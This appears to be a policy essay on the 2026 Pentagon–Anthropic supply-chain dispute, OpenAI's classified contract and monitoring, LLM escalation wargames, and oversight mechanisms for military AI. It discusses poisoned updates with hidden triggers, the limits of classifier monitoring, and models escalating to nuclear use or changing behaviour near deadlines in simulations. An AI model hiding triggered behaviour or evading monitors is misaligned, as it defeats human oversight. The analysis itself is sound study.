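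Michael set out the formal justification in a four-page memo on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here", which makes it hard to believe that he saw the company as a likely saboteur at the time.

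The government's technical argument also changed. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions of the model. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" an update.

A poisoned update is at least possible. Testers will usually find a plain refusal if they test the task in question, but they may well miss a model that behaves normally until its input contains a rare combination of words. According to Huamani (2026), government lawyers told the California court that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware. But this applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other models of its kind. The same opacity also weakens any trust in trained safeguards,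 because if the Pentagon cannot find a hidden refusal by testing, it also cannot confirm by testing that a model will always refuse an unlawful order.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The statute in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that a company which openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary under this statute. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment. Michael wrote this one instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

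The statute in the Washington case is broader, covering "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing in wartime, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas reasoned that training a model to refuse tasks is a way of manipulating it. He also reasoned that the statute does not require a bad motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

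Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its contract terms by technical means. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able" to enforce them through training, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. The two rulings can both be right, because Lin was describing the model already on the network and Katsas was worried about the next model. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

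The judges disagreed on the free speech question. Katsas concluded that Anthropic's refusal to sign caused the break, because the company had called for limits on AI for years and the Pentagon had kept buying from it. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints this part of his opinion. Lin pointed out that the restrictions had also been in place for years, and that nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. The Pentagon's offer to keep bargaining after the designation supports Lin, at least on whether officials really feared sabotage. It doesn't show whether they were angry about the criticism or the refusal, and they were probably angry about both.

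The Washington ruling matters more for safeguards than the speech dispute does, because Katsas treated trained restrictions as a legal reason to exclude a product, even if the supplier meant well. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that the same reasoning could apply to any developer able to push an update. At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent, she wrote that a contractor would now have to "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". A company that wants Pentagon business therefore has a reason to train fewer refusals into its models, or at least to get the Pentagon's consent to them first.

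### The position in December 2026

The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The Washington ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government, and Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic against the other designation and the president's order. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,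 2026).

In March the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Claude, a period that ended at the start of September. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 10 September that 90% of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael ruled out the company's return in October. Asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities" (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), which leaves open whether it had other uses.

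### OpenAI's terms and the eight suppliers

Hours after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI's account of the deal, includes extracts from the contract and lists three red lines. The models may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a social credit system. But the contract lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused to accept.

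OpenAI ties its red lines to existing rules. Under the contract extract on weapons, the Pentagon may not use the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The extract cites Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each attack. On paper, this red line therefore adds very little to the Pentagon's existing restrictions. OpenAI says that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later, looser policy would not weaken it. This is an advantage over a bare promise to obey the law. In early March, after public criticism, the company added wording against the deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

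The technical safeguards go further than the contract. OpenAI says that it supplies its models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, that it runs its own safety software there, and that employees with security clearances stay involved. It says that it can run and update classifiers, which are programs that check how people use the model, to verify that nobody crosses the red lines. If this works as described, OpenAI can monitor classified use in a way that Anthropic could not. In a memo to his staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". His company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the customer, but no outsider has published a test that would prove him wrong. A classifier can also check only the text that passes through it, and a request to rank 40 vehicles by military value looks the same whether an officer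 will study the list or a program will send it straight to a drone.

Supplying a model only through the cloud prevents its use by a drone that has lost its radio link, but it doesn't prevent a model in a data centre from choosing targets for drones that are still connected.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. It described the purpose as lawful operational use and did not publish the contracts. The technology newspaper The Information had reported in April that Google's terms required the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. If so, the government can have the safeguards loosened, which is nearly the opposite of what OpenAI describes. Nvidia and Reflection work on open-weight models,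 which the Pentagon could in principle retrain without the companies' help.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used games to test whether trained behaviour restrains a model in a war. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues (2024), began most of this work. In each simulation, one model played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each leader chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

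All five models escalated at times, often without an obvious trigger, and tended to build up arms. They rarely launched nuclear strikes. The most violent and least predictable model was GPT-4-Base, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model helpful and cautious. This suggests that such training restrains a model, but a base model is also worse at following instructions, and some of its choices may have been close to random. All five models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as history.

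The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, published by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues in 2025, tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. The models gave a single recommendation for each scenario and did not play out a game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended escalation less often than Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. An army that changes its model supplier may therefore get different advice about the same crisis without anyone intending it. The models also tended to recommend milder actions to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

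The results look much worse when models play against each other. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders of nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and more than 300 turns. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games (95%), but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence for a while.

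GPT-5.2's behaviour is the most relevant to safeguards. It was restrained and usually lost in games without a fixed end, but it escalated sharply when it knew a deadline was coming. A buyer who had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it cautious. Trained restraint like this can depend on details of the situation that testers overlook.

The 95% figure is not a forecast, because Payne built the game around nuclear crises and gave the models many nuclear options of increasing severity. Random accidents also made some actions more severe than the model had chosen. The models played only 21 games, no humans played the same game for comparison, and newer versions have since replaced all three models. No army says it lets a chatbot make a head of state's decisions. The closest real use is an officer asking a model for options. A model that never proposed backing down would narrow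 the officer's choices, even if the officer made the decision.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth and Michael argue that decisions about war belong to an elected government, and that voters cannot remove the head of a software company. Michael welcomed the Washington ruling because no private company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command". In his statement of 26 February, Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He claimed only the right not to sell Claude for two purposes.

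A company's refusal to sell does not give it a veto if the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and within three months the Pentagon had eight. Anthropic had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon's stronger argument is that switching takes time. Six months after the order to remove Claude, some classified work still depended on it, and many military operations are over much sooner than that. An army that has built a model into its planning cannot switch in the week it discovers a restriction. This is a good reason to settle the terms before deployment and to refuse a supplier whose terms are unacceptable, but it does not explain why the Pentagon also had to label Anthropic a security risk. Lin likewise said that the Pentagon could choose any vendor it liked but could not punish Anthropic.

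The "any lawful use" standard also depends on US law, which has few rules on the disputed uses. No US statute requires a person to approve an attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 itself. A promise to stay within the law is therefore partly a promise to follow rules that the Pentagon controls. Congress could fix this by passing Senator Kelly's provision on human responsibility for lethal force, so that elected politicians set the limit.

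Company limits are also vulnerable to commercial pressure. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks, and a company with less money or fewer scruples might have given up the last two. Investors can press a company to relax its terms, and so can a customer spending $200 million. But the supplier often knows best where its model fails. Amodei's January proposals drew on what Anthropic had seen of Claude's "edge cases, and failure modes", and a general who ignored this would make a worse decision without making it any more democratic. It would be sensible for elected officials to decide whether the country should have autonomous weapons at all, and for testers independent of both the military and the supplier to decide whether a given model is reliable enough for one. The Pentagon and its suppliers have not publicly set up such an arrangement.

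### Uses that the red lines allow

Both companies' red lines on weapons concern systems that act without a person, so they barely restrict decision support, which makes up most military AI. Claude reportedly ranked targets and drafted legal justifications inside Maven. This broke neither of Anthropic's bans because officers still approved the strikes, and it would have broken neither even if each approval had taken 20 seconds. Leaving a school on a target list because of an outdated label would not violate the red lines either.

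This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's reasoning. He held that Claude was too unreliable to fire a weapon because the consequences of a mistake were so grave. A wrong ranking can have the same consequences if the officer reading it is in a hurry. Human review makes ranking less dangerous, but neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has shown by how much.

A supplier's terms for decision support could require a second source for every target that its model ranks highly, or forbid customers to use the same model to rank a target and to draft the legal case for striking it. Such terms would address the actual weak points in the Iran campaign. But they would also bring the company much closer to the "approval role in the operational decision chain" that Michael accused Anthropic of wanting, and the company could not see whether anyone obeyed them on a classified network.

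## Observers that can block an attack

A blocking observer sits between the part of a system that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out. It is meant to work even if an army ignores a supplier's terms or a model's training fails. Engineers have designed such observers for armed robots since the 2000s, and US fighter aircraft carry a similar system. There is no public evidence that any army uses one to check targets in a current war.

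### The ethical governor

In 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked the US Army to fund research on keeping armed robots within the law of war. He received $300,000 over three years, far less than any of his earlier Pentagon grants, according to Communications of the ACM. The main result was the ethical governor, which he named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes it as a deliberate bottleneck that forces a second opinion before a robot uses lethal force.

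The robot's ordinary control software proposes an action, such as dropping a bomb on a convoy. The governor receives this proposal and sensor data that gives each object a class (for example "combatant") and a level of certainty. It can also use intelligence from the military's data network, and it has a list of written constraints. Constraints based on the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force, change with each mission, while those based on the law of war stay the same, and changing them takes two people.

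Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation, in a logical form that a program can evaluate. The ban on attacking cultural property, for instance, applies if "target identified" and "target near a cultural landmark" are both true. The governor turns the sensor and map data into true-or-false statements like these and runs four tests:

1. Is the certainty about the target above the threshold for this mission?
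2. Does the attack comply with every prohibition?
3. Does at least one obligation require the attack?
4. Is there a way to attack that keeps civilian harm within the limit for this target?

The robot may fire only if all four answers are yes. The third test is stricter than the law, which doesn't require an attack to be compulsory, so a robot without orders holds its fire. For a robot with orders, the degree of restraint depends on the commander. One obligation in the demonstration was simply "Enemy convoys must be engaged".

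For the fourth test, the governor starts with the most effective weapon. It goes through the positions from which that weapon would destroy the target, discards any that would break a prohibition, and estimates the deaths and damage for the rest. If even the best position would cause too much harm, it tries a less effective weapon, and if none passes, it blocks the attack. The limit on harm comes from a table that grades targets from 1 to 5 by military importance. An attack on a grade 1 target may cause no collateral damage, while one on a grade 5 target may cause a lot. Arkin and colleagues made up these values for the demonstration. It is disputed whether any program could calculate proportionality.

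They tested the governor on a simulated drone. They set the drone's control software to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor could prevent an attack. In one scenario, based on a news report from 2006, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor applied the rule on cultural property and blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release positions from which the bomb would have damaged either building. It selected one that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi.

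The logic therefore ran as written. But the simulation supplied the correct labels, so it did not test whether a real governor could recognise a cemetery or tell fighters from mourners. Arkin and colleagues had not built the perception needed to do this in a war. They call accurate identification a "major assumption" of their research, and they had not yet chosen a method for weighing sensor readings against outside intelligence.

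### Who can overrule the governor

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) proposes rules for when a commander disagrees with the governor. A single operator can immediately stop the robot from firing, but firing against the governor's refusal takes coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must first read and tick off an explanation of each rule the attack would break. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

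Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out this second kind of override, since the system could then err only on the side of not firing. Their claim is too optimistic because, although nobody could then force the robot to break its rules, the governor could still allow an unlawful attack if a sensor had labelled a civilian as a combatant.

The design also has a small flaw in how it calculates the final permission to fire. It uses an "exclusive or", so an override reverses the governor's decision. Suppose an operator presses stop and, a moment later, the governor withdraws its own permission because it has detected a hospital. If the system applies the rule literally, the two stop signals cancel out and the weapon can fire. Separate signals for "stop" and "fire anyway" would solve this, and a finished version would probably have had them, since the two overrides follow very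 different procedures. Even so, a blocking mechanism needs to be tested for this kind of fault.

The researchers had built only part of the software that advises operators of their responsibility. They tested it by having an experimenter play an inexperienced user in two missions, and the right warnings appeared on the screen. The test did not show whether soldiers would heed the warnings, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that they always would.

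### Minimally just AI

Arkin's governor has to reason about nearly everything that makes an attack lawful. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, consider this too ambitious and propose "minimally-just" AI, which refuses only a short list of clear wrongs. People choose the target in the usual way. The weapon then checks for protected symbols (such as a red cross), protected sites and signs of surrender. If it detects one that the planners did not expect, it abandons the target, follows a failsafe instruction and logs the refusal for later review.

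The main advantage of a short list is that engineers can test it. They can photograph red crosses in rain, at an angle or under dust, and count how many the weapon recognises. No comparable test exists for a program that balances civilian deaths against military advantage, because people disagree about the right answers. Galliott and Scholz also argue that elaborate machine ethics adds new ways to make fatal mistakes, especially where interests conflict. Their observer can only block an attack that a person has ordered. These are good reasons to build the narrow version first.

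One of the accidents they want to prevent is a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it. Checks at headquarters do little to prevent this, because the train may not have been in sight when the officer approved the strike. A sensor on the bomb could detect the train, but trains carry no protective emblem, so the weapon would have to recognise trains as well, and the list of things to recognise would soon grow long. Schools do not normally carry the red cross either, so a missile that looked only for emblems would probably have found none at Minab. Galliott and Scholz also suggest programming the locations of schools and hospitals into weapons, which would have helped at Minab only if that list had been more up to date than the targeting database.

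One objection is that an enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. This is a war crime if it leads to death or serious injury, but the prohibition does not deter everyone. Galliott and Scholz reply that an army can check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that the weapon reacts only to emblems the planners did not expect. Planners can therefore still attack a site if they have established that its emblem is fake. But they can also attack if they wrongly believe it is fake, or if they know that civilians are present and accept their deaths. An observer that reacts only to what planners did not expect would not have stopped the Jabalia strike, because senior Israeli officers expected heavy casualties.

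An enemy who wants a hospital destroyed could also try to hide its emblem from the software. In 2017 researchers showed that markings resembling wear and tear could make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign every time. Another team then found that the same signs did not fool a detector, which first has to locate the sign in the whole picture. Galliott and Scholz find this reassuring but want more research. Tests on road signs photographed from a car are weak evidence about whether markings could hide a red cross from a diving missile.

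The failsafe instruction is also difficult to design for missiles. A drone can circle or fly home if its attack is blocked, but a missile already in its final dive will still come down. Planners would need a safe alternative impact point for each strike, or a way to disarm the warhead in flight.

### The digital emblem

An observer could recognise protected objects more reliably if the objects carried electronic identification. By the 1970s the ICRC had concluded that a visual emblem alone no longer gave enough protection, and in 1977 Additional Protocol I set a precedent by adding light and radio signals. A medical aircraft, for example, can show a flashing blue light.

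Since 2020 the ICRC has worked on a digital emblem that would mark the digital infrastructure of hospitals and humanitarian organisations, so that cyber operators can see that the law protects it, as ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains. It would work as a cryptographic certificate. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has set up a working group for it, according to Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust*. The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent adopted a resolution encouraging the ICRC to keep clarifying the emblem's purpose with states. Standardisation was still under way in January 2026, when ICRC's *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026) stressed that the emblem is not a cybersecurity tool. It shows a hacker that a server belongs to a hospital but cannot keep the hacker out. The project's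 second phase began in Geneva on 9 July, according to Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026).

As designed, the emblem would protect a hospital's server but not the building. A drone could use it only if someone extended the system, perhaps with a radio beacon that broadcasts a signed certificate and the building's coordinates. A certificate is much harder to forge than a painted cross, and the issuer could cancel it if soldiers took over the building. The main advantage for an observer would be that the information comes from the hospital rather than from the attacker's own files.

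A beacon can also lose power or be jammed. It would reveal the exact location of hospitals to forces that deliberately attack them, which would be a serious risk in Sudan. Engineers would also have to make sure that no weapon treats a missing signal, like that of the British Tornado's transponder, as permission to fire. Most civilian buildings will never have any emblem.

### A simple component that overrides a complex one

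Software engineers use a technique called runtime enforcement for complex programs that may perform very well but that nobody can prove will always behave. They pair the complex program with a simpler one that they can check thoroughly. The complex program stays in control unless its next action would cross a written limit, in which case the simple program blocks that action or substitutes a safe one. The engineers then need to prove only that the simple program is correct and that the complex one cannot bypass it.

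The US Air Force has used a version of this idea on its F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the complex component. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could still pull up, the system takes over, rolls the wings level, climbs and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had passed out and was diving over Arizona. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

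This is good evidence that armed forces will accept a machine that overrides a person, if it works. But avoiding the ground is much easier than avoiding an unlawful attack. Mountains don't move, so a terrain map stays accurate for years, whereas a building that was once part of the naval base at Minab became a school. Nobody disputes what counts as a crash. A false alarm causes only a few seconds of unwanted climb, yet the designers still ranked "do not impede" the pilot above avoiding collisions, because pilots would have switched off a system that kept taking the controls. The terrain map's accuracy also doesn't depend on the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

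In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) tested whether enforcement can work for ethical rules, using a care robot for diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. They wrote nine groups of instructions and revised them after interviews with four academic experts. Each rule has a default and a series of exceptions, and later exceptions take priority. For example, if a patient is not exercising, the robot by default shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead, and if the exercise has caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

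The researchers translated these rules into a formal model, which a separate program runs alongside the robot. When conditions change, the program works out what the rules require and sends the robot a task that overrides its existing plans. In 750 test cases with random conditions, the program chose the correct action every time. The whole process took 76.1 milliseconds on average and at most 104. A drone at 100 km/h covers about two metres in 76 milliseconds, so a small set of rules would not slow a weapon down much. Larger sets might, because in further tests with up to 1,200 clauses, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of rules.

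The program scored perfectly, but the test software told it which conditions applied, so it never had to recognise from sensor data that a patient was ill. The expected answers came from the same rules the program was given, so the test checked whether it follows those rules, not whether the rules are good. The team also showed the representative exercise rule working on a real humanoid robot.

A weapon would need a different arrangement. The care robot's enforcer relies on the robot's own sensors for information and on the robot's own software to carry out its commands. If the sensors are wrong, the enforcer applies a correct rule to false information, and if the software doesn't carry out a command, the command has no effect. Arkin's design handles the second problem better, because his governor controls the path between the software and the weapon.

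Some proposals would use AI for the checking as well. *Keeping Autonomous Weapons Ethical* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018) describes a proposal for fast "AI Guardians" that oversee autonomous weapons. A trained guardian might recognise a dangerous situation that no rule covers. But it would be about as hard to verify as the weapon it oversees, and if it had been trained on similar images, it would probably make similar mistakes.

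### Two architectures from 2026

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, an enforcement system for AI agents in business, government and defence. In the military version, a planner writes a mission plan in the usual operation order format and attaches rules that software can apply. An officer approves the plan, which makes the rules binding on the machine and puts the officer's name on record. A component called the legal interlock checks each action against the rules before the machine takes it, then allows it, denies it or refers it to a named commander.

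On a drone, a dedicated chip would do the checking, so the limits would hold without a radio link. The plan can include fixed limits on area and time, beyond which the drone's authority lapses. For the most serious attacks, the plan can require separate approval from several interlocks, such as one administered for the commander and another for a legal officer, so that someone who hacked one interlock could not authorise an attack alone.

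The architecture is still a design, and it needs a formal specification and an analysis of how an attacker might defeat it, as Blycha and colleagues acknowledge. They are running simulations but have no results yet. Their worked example is an unarmed search-and-rescue drone in a fictional exercise, and they leave lethal weapons to a later paper. Under their design, the commander and the legal officer make the judgements on distinction and proportionality.

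The interlock would reject targeting data if it could not verify where the data came from or that nobody had altered them. This is a useful defence against an enemy who plants false targets. It would not have prevented the strike on Minab, because the entry for the school was a genuine, unaltered US intelligence record. A digital signature can prove who wrote a record but not that the record is still true. Planners could add a rule that rejects old intelligence, but it would have to check the age of the underlying image, because a new database entry can be based on a seven-year-old picture.

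Synthesized Command and Control, Elise Annett and James Giordano's model with human checkpoints, has changed over time. In September 2025, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) called for immediate human approval whenever a system designates or attacks a target, cutoffs that could halt a mission, and supervisors who could override the machine. By May 2026, in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano were calling approval of each strike a solution that is "as obvious as it is wrong". They argued that by the time a person sees the request, software has already positioned forces and ranked targets, so the person has little left to choose. The Iran campaign supports this criticism of last-minute approval.

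Their remedy is to build the commander's intent into the software from the start, which they describe with mathematics from signal processing. A(*f*) stands for the AI's own behaviour, sorted by how quickly it changes. Lasting goals and policy limits are the low frequencies, and rapid reactions to local events are the high ones. A weighting function, W(*f*), strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, depending on the mission and the acceptable risk, much as an audio equaliser can turn down the treble and leave the bass alone. The result, S(*f*), is what the system actually does.

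This seems unlikely to stop an attack on a hospital, because the ban on such attacks is close to absolute and a weighting only weakens some behaviour. Setting the weight of all rapid reactions to zero would also disable the useful ones, and a decision to bomb a particular building has no obvious frequency. Annett and Giordano report no tests. Their control is also not an observer constraint, because it works inside the system it is meant to govern. If the software mistakes a hospital for a barracks, it will apply the commander's intent for barracks.

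The two proposals would work at different stages, so an army could in principle use both. Built-in intent might reduce the number of bad attacks suggested early on, but the army would still need a hard yes-or-no check just before an attack, and of the two only the legal interlock offers one.

### Use in current wars

No public source shows that targeting in Gaza, Iran, Ukraine, Russia or Sudan uses an observer that can block an attack. Palantir's new check in Maven comes closest, but nothing public indicates that it can stop an attack, and the monitor in Claude Gov cannot block anything. Fixed limits on a drone's area or flight time block some attacks, but they apply regardless of what the target is.

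A secret observer could exist. Publicising one would help an army answer accusations of recklessness, but revealing the details could let an enemy imitate whatever triggers a refusal. Arkin's experience suggests interest was limited, at least at first. When Communications of the ACM asked whether the Pentagon would use his system, he said he did not know and that researchers usually get little or no feedback after they hand in a project. He later told Robohub that his team had developed a version of the governor for health care.

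### A thousand proposed attacks

A blocking observer could stop lawful attacks as well as unlawful ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose targeting software proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 950 are lawful and 50 are unlawful because they are on protected objects such as schools and hospitals. The observer blocks 90% of the unlawful attacks and wrongly blocks 10% of the lawful ones. It stops 45 unlawful attacks and 95 lawful ones, and 5 unlawful attacks get through.

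The observer has cut the number of attacks on protected objects by 90%, but about two-thirds of its refusals are wrong. Officers will notice this, and if they start overriding every second refusal without checking it, they will release about 22 of the 45 unlawful attacks the observer had stopped. Investigating each of the 140 refusals for 20 minutes would take 47 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 1,000 targets. An observer can therefore help a small staff choose which targets to investigate, as long as each refusal stands until someone has investigated it.

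As targeting software improves, a larger share of the observer's refusals will be false alarms. If only 5 of the 1,000 proposed attacks were on protected objects, the same observer would catch four or five of them and still block about 100 lawful attacks. More than 95% of its refusals would be wrong, and commanders would be tempted to switch it off. The designers of the ground-collision system anticipated this problem. A targeting observer would probably need a rate of false refusals much lower than 10%.

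Now suppose the observer uses the same outdated map as the targeting software, and 28 of the 50 protected objects are on the target list because of that map. Those 28 are also mislabelled for the observer, so it misses them all, however good its rules are. It still catches 90% of the other 22, or about 20, so its overall catch rate falls to 40% and 30 attacks on protected objects get through.

| Observer | Unlawful attacks stopped | Unlawful attacks that get through | Lawful attacks blocked |
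|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Catches 90%, separate data | 45 | 5 | 95 |
| Catches 40%, shared map | 20 | 30 | 95 |
| Catches 60%, separate data | 30 | 20 | 95 |
| Shared-map observer, then the 60% observer | 38 | 12 | About 180 |

A mediocre observer with its own data lets fewer unlawful attacks through than a skilful one with a shared map. Improving the skilful one hardly helps, because 28 unlawful attacks would still get through even if it caught every error that did not come from the map. Adding a separate observer helps a lot, but the two together block almost twice as many lawful attacks if their false refusals are independent.

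Tests can miss this weakness if the testers take their correct answers from the outdated map. They would then count all 28 map errors as lawful attacks that the observer rightly allowed, and the observer would seem to catch 90% of unlawful attacks. The mistake would go unnoticed until someone compared the map with the ground.

Useful separate data might include a recent satellite picture, a list of schools from an education ministry or images from the weapon's own camera. The camera gives the most recent view but leaves the least time to act. Two sources may share an origin, for instance if both copied the same old list, so an army would have to trace where each one gets its information. It could also test the observer, much as it could test human reviewers, by planting errors in the main map.

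## Observers that record

A recording observer can help investigators work out why an attack happened, so that the army can fix the fault and a court can decide who was to blame. Without a record, even a basic question about an AI-assisted strike may have no answer. This happened in 2026, when journalists asked the US military about a 2024 death in Iraq.

### A death in Iraq

On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a deadly drone attack on a US base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, said machine-learning software had helped narrow down the targets for the 2 February strikes, according to The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024).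 Bloomberg's *US used AI to help find Middle East targets for airstrikes* (2024) reports that she also said a person checked every step involving AI.

The US military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. The civilian-harm report from CJTF-OIR, the US-led task force against Islamic State, lists the strikes on that date near Al-Qaim in Iraq and al-Mayadeen in Syria. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in air strikes, identified al-Rawi as the victim. Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error.

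Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes the reply from a Centcom spokesperson, who first said that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described. This answer concerned a single strike, but Hehir later described it more broadly, saying that the Pentagon could not determine whether it had used AI in strikes in Iraq in 2024.

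The spokesperson's two statements can both be true, but then the first has very little value. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and says they have not examined the technology used to choose the target. If a file has no entry for AI, an investigator will find no indication of AI in it, whether or not an algorithm picked out the car. Maven may well keep logs that the spokesperson had not seen or could not discuss. In that case the military had a record but could not connect it to the strike, which helps the family no more than having no record.

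Outsiders have a similar problem with the school at Minab. An expert quoted in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) said an AI error was possible but hard to judge without knowing what intelligence had gone into the system.

### What the record should hold

Suppose an army bombs a water tanker that its software had labelled a rocket launcher. The table lists what the system should have saved. The findings in it are invented.

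| Saved item | Question it answers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data, with time and place | Was the tanker recognisable in the pictures? | Yes, but only in an image from another angle |
| Model version | Did an update cause the fault, and which other targets did this version label? | The army had installed it two days earlier |
| Recommendation and confidence | Did the software make the mistake, and what score did it give? | "Launcher", 0.62 |
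| What the operator saw | Could the operator have noticed? | The screen showed the label but not the score |
| Time taken | Did anyone really check? | 14 seconds |
| What the operator changed | Did a person introduce the error or correct part of it? | The operator moved the aim point and kept the label |

If one item is missing, the inquiry can easily blame the wrong person. An investigator who finds the score of 0.62 in a log but has no copy of the screen may conclude that the operator ignored a warning, when the operator never saw it and the army should change the display.

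Engineers can also rerun the case with the sensor data and the model, for example adding the second image to see whether the label changes. To allow this, the army has to keep the model itself, because a version number is useless if the supplier has deleted that version. A rerun is less informative for a language model, which may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the file has to include the original output.

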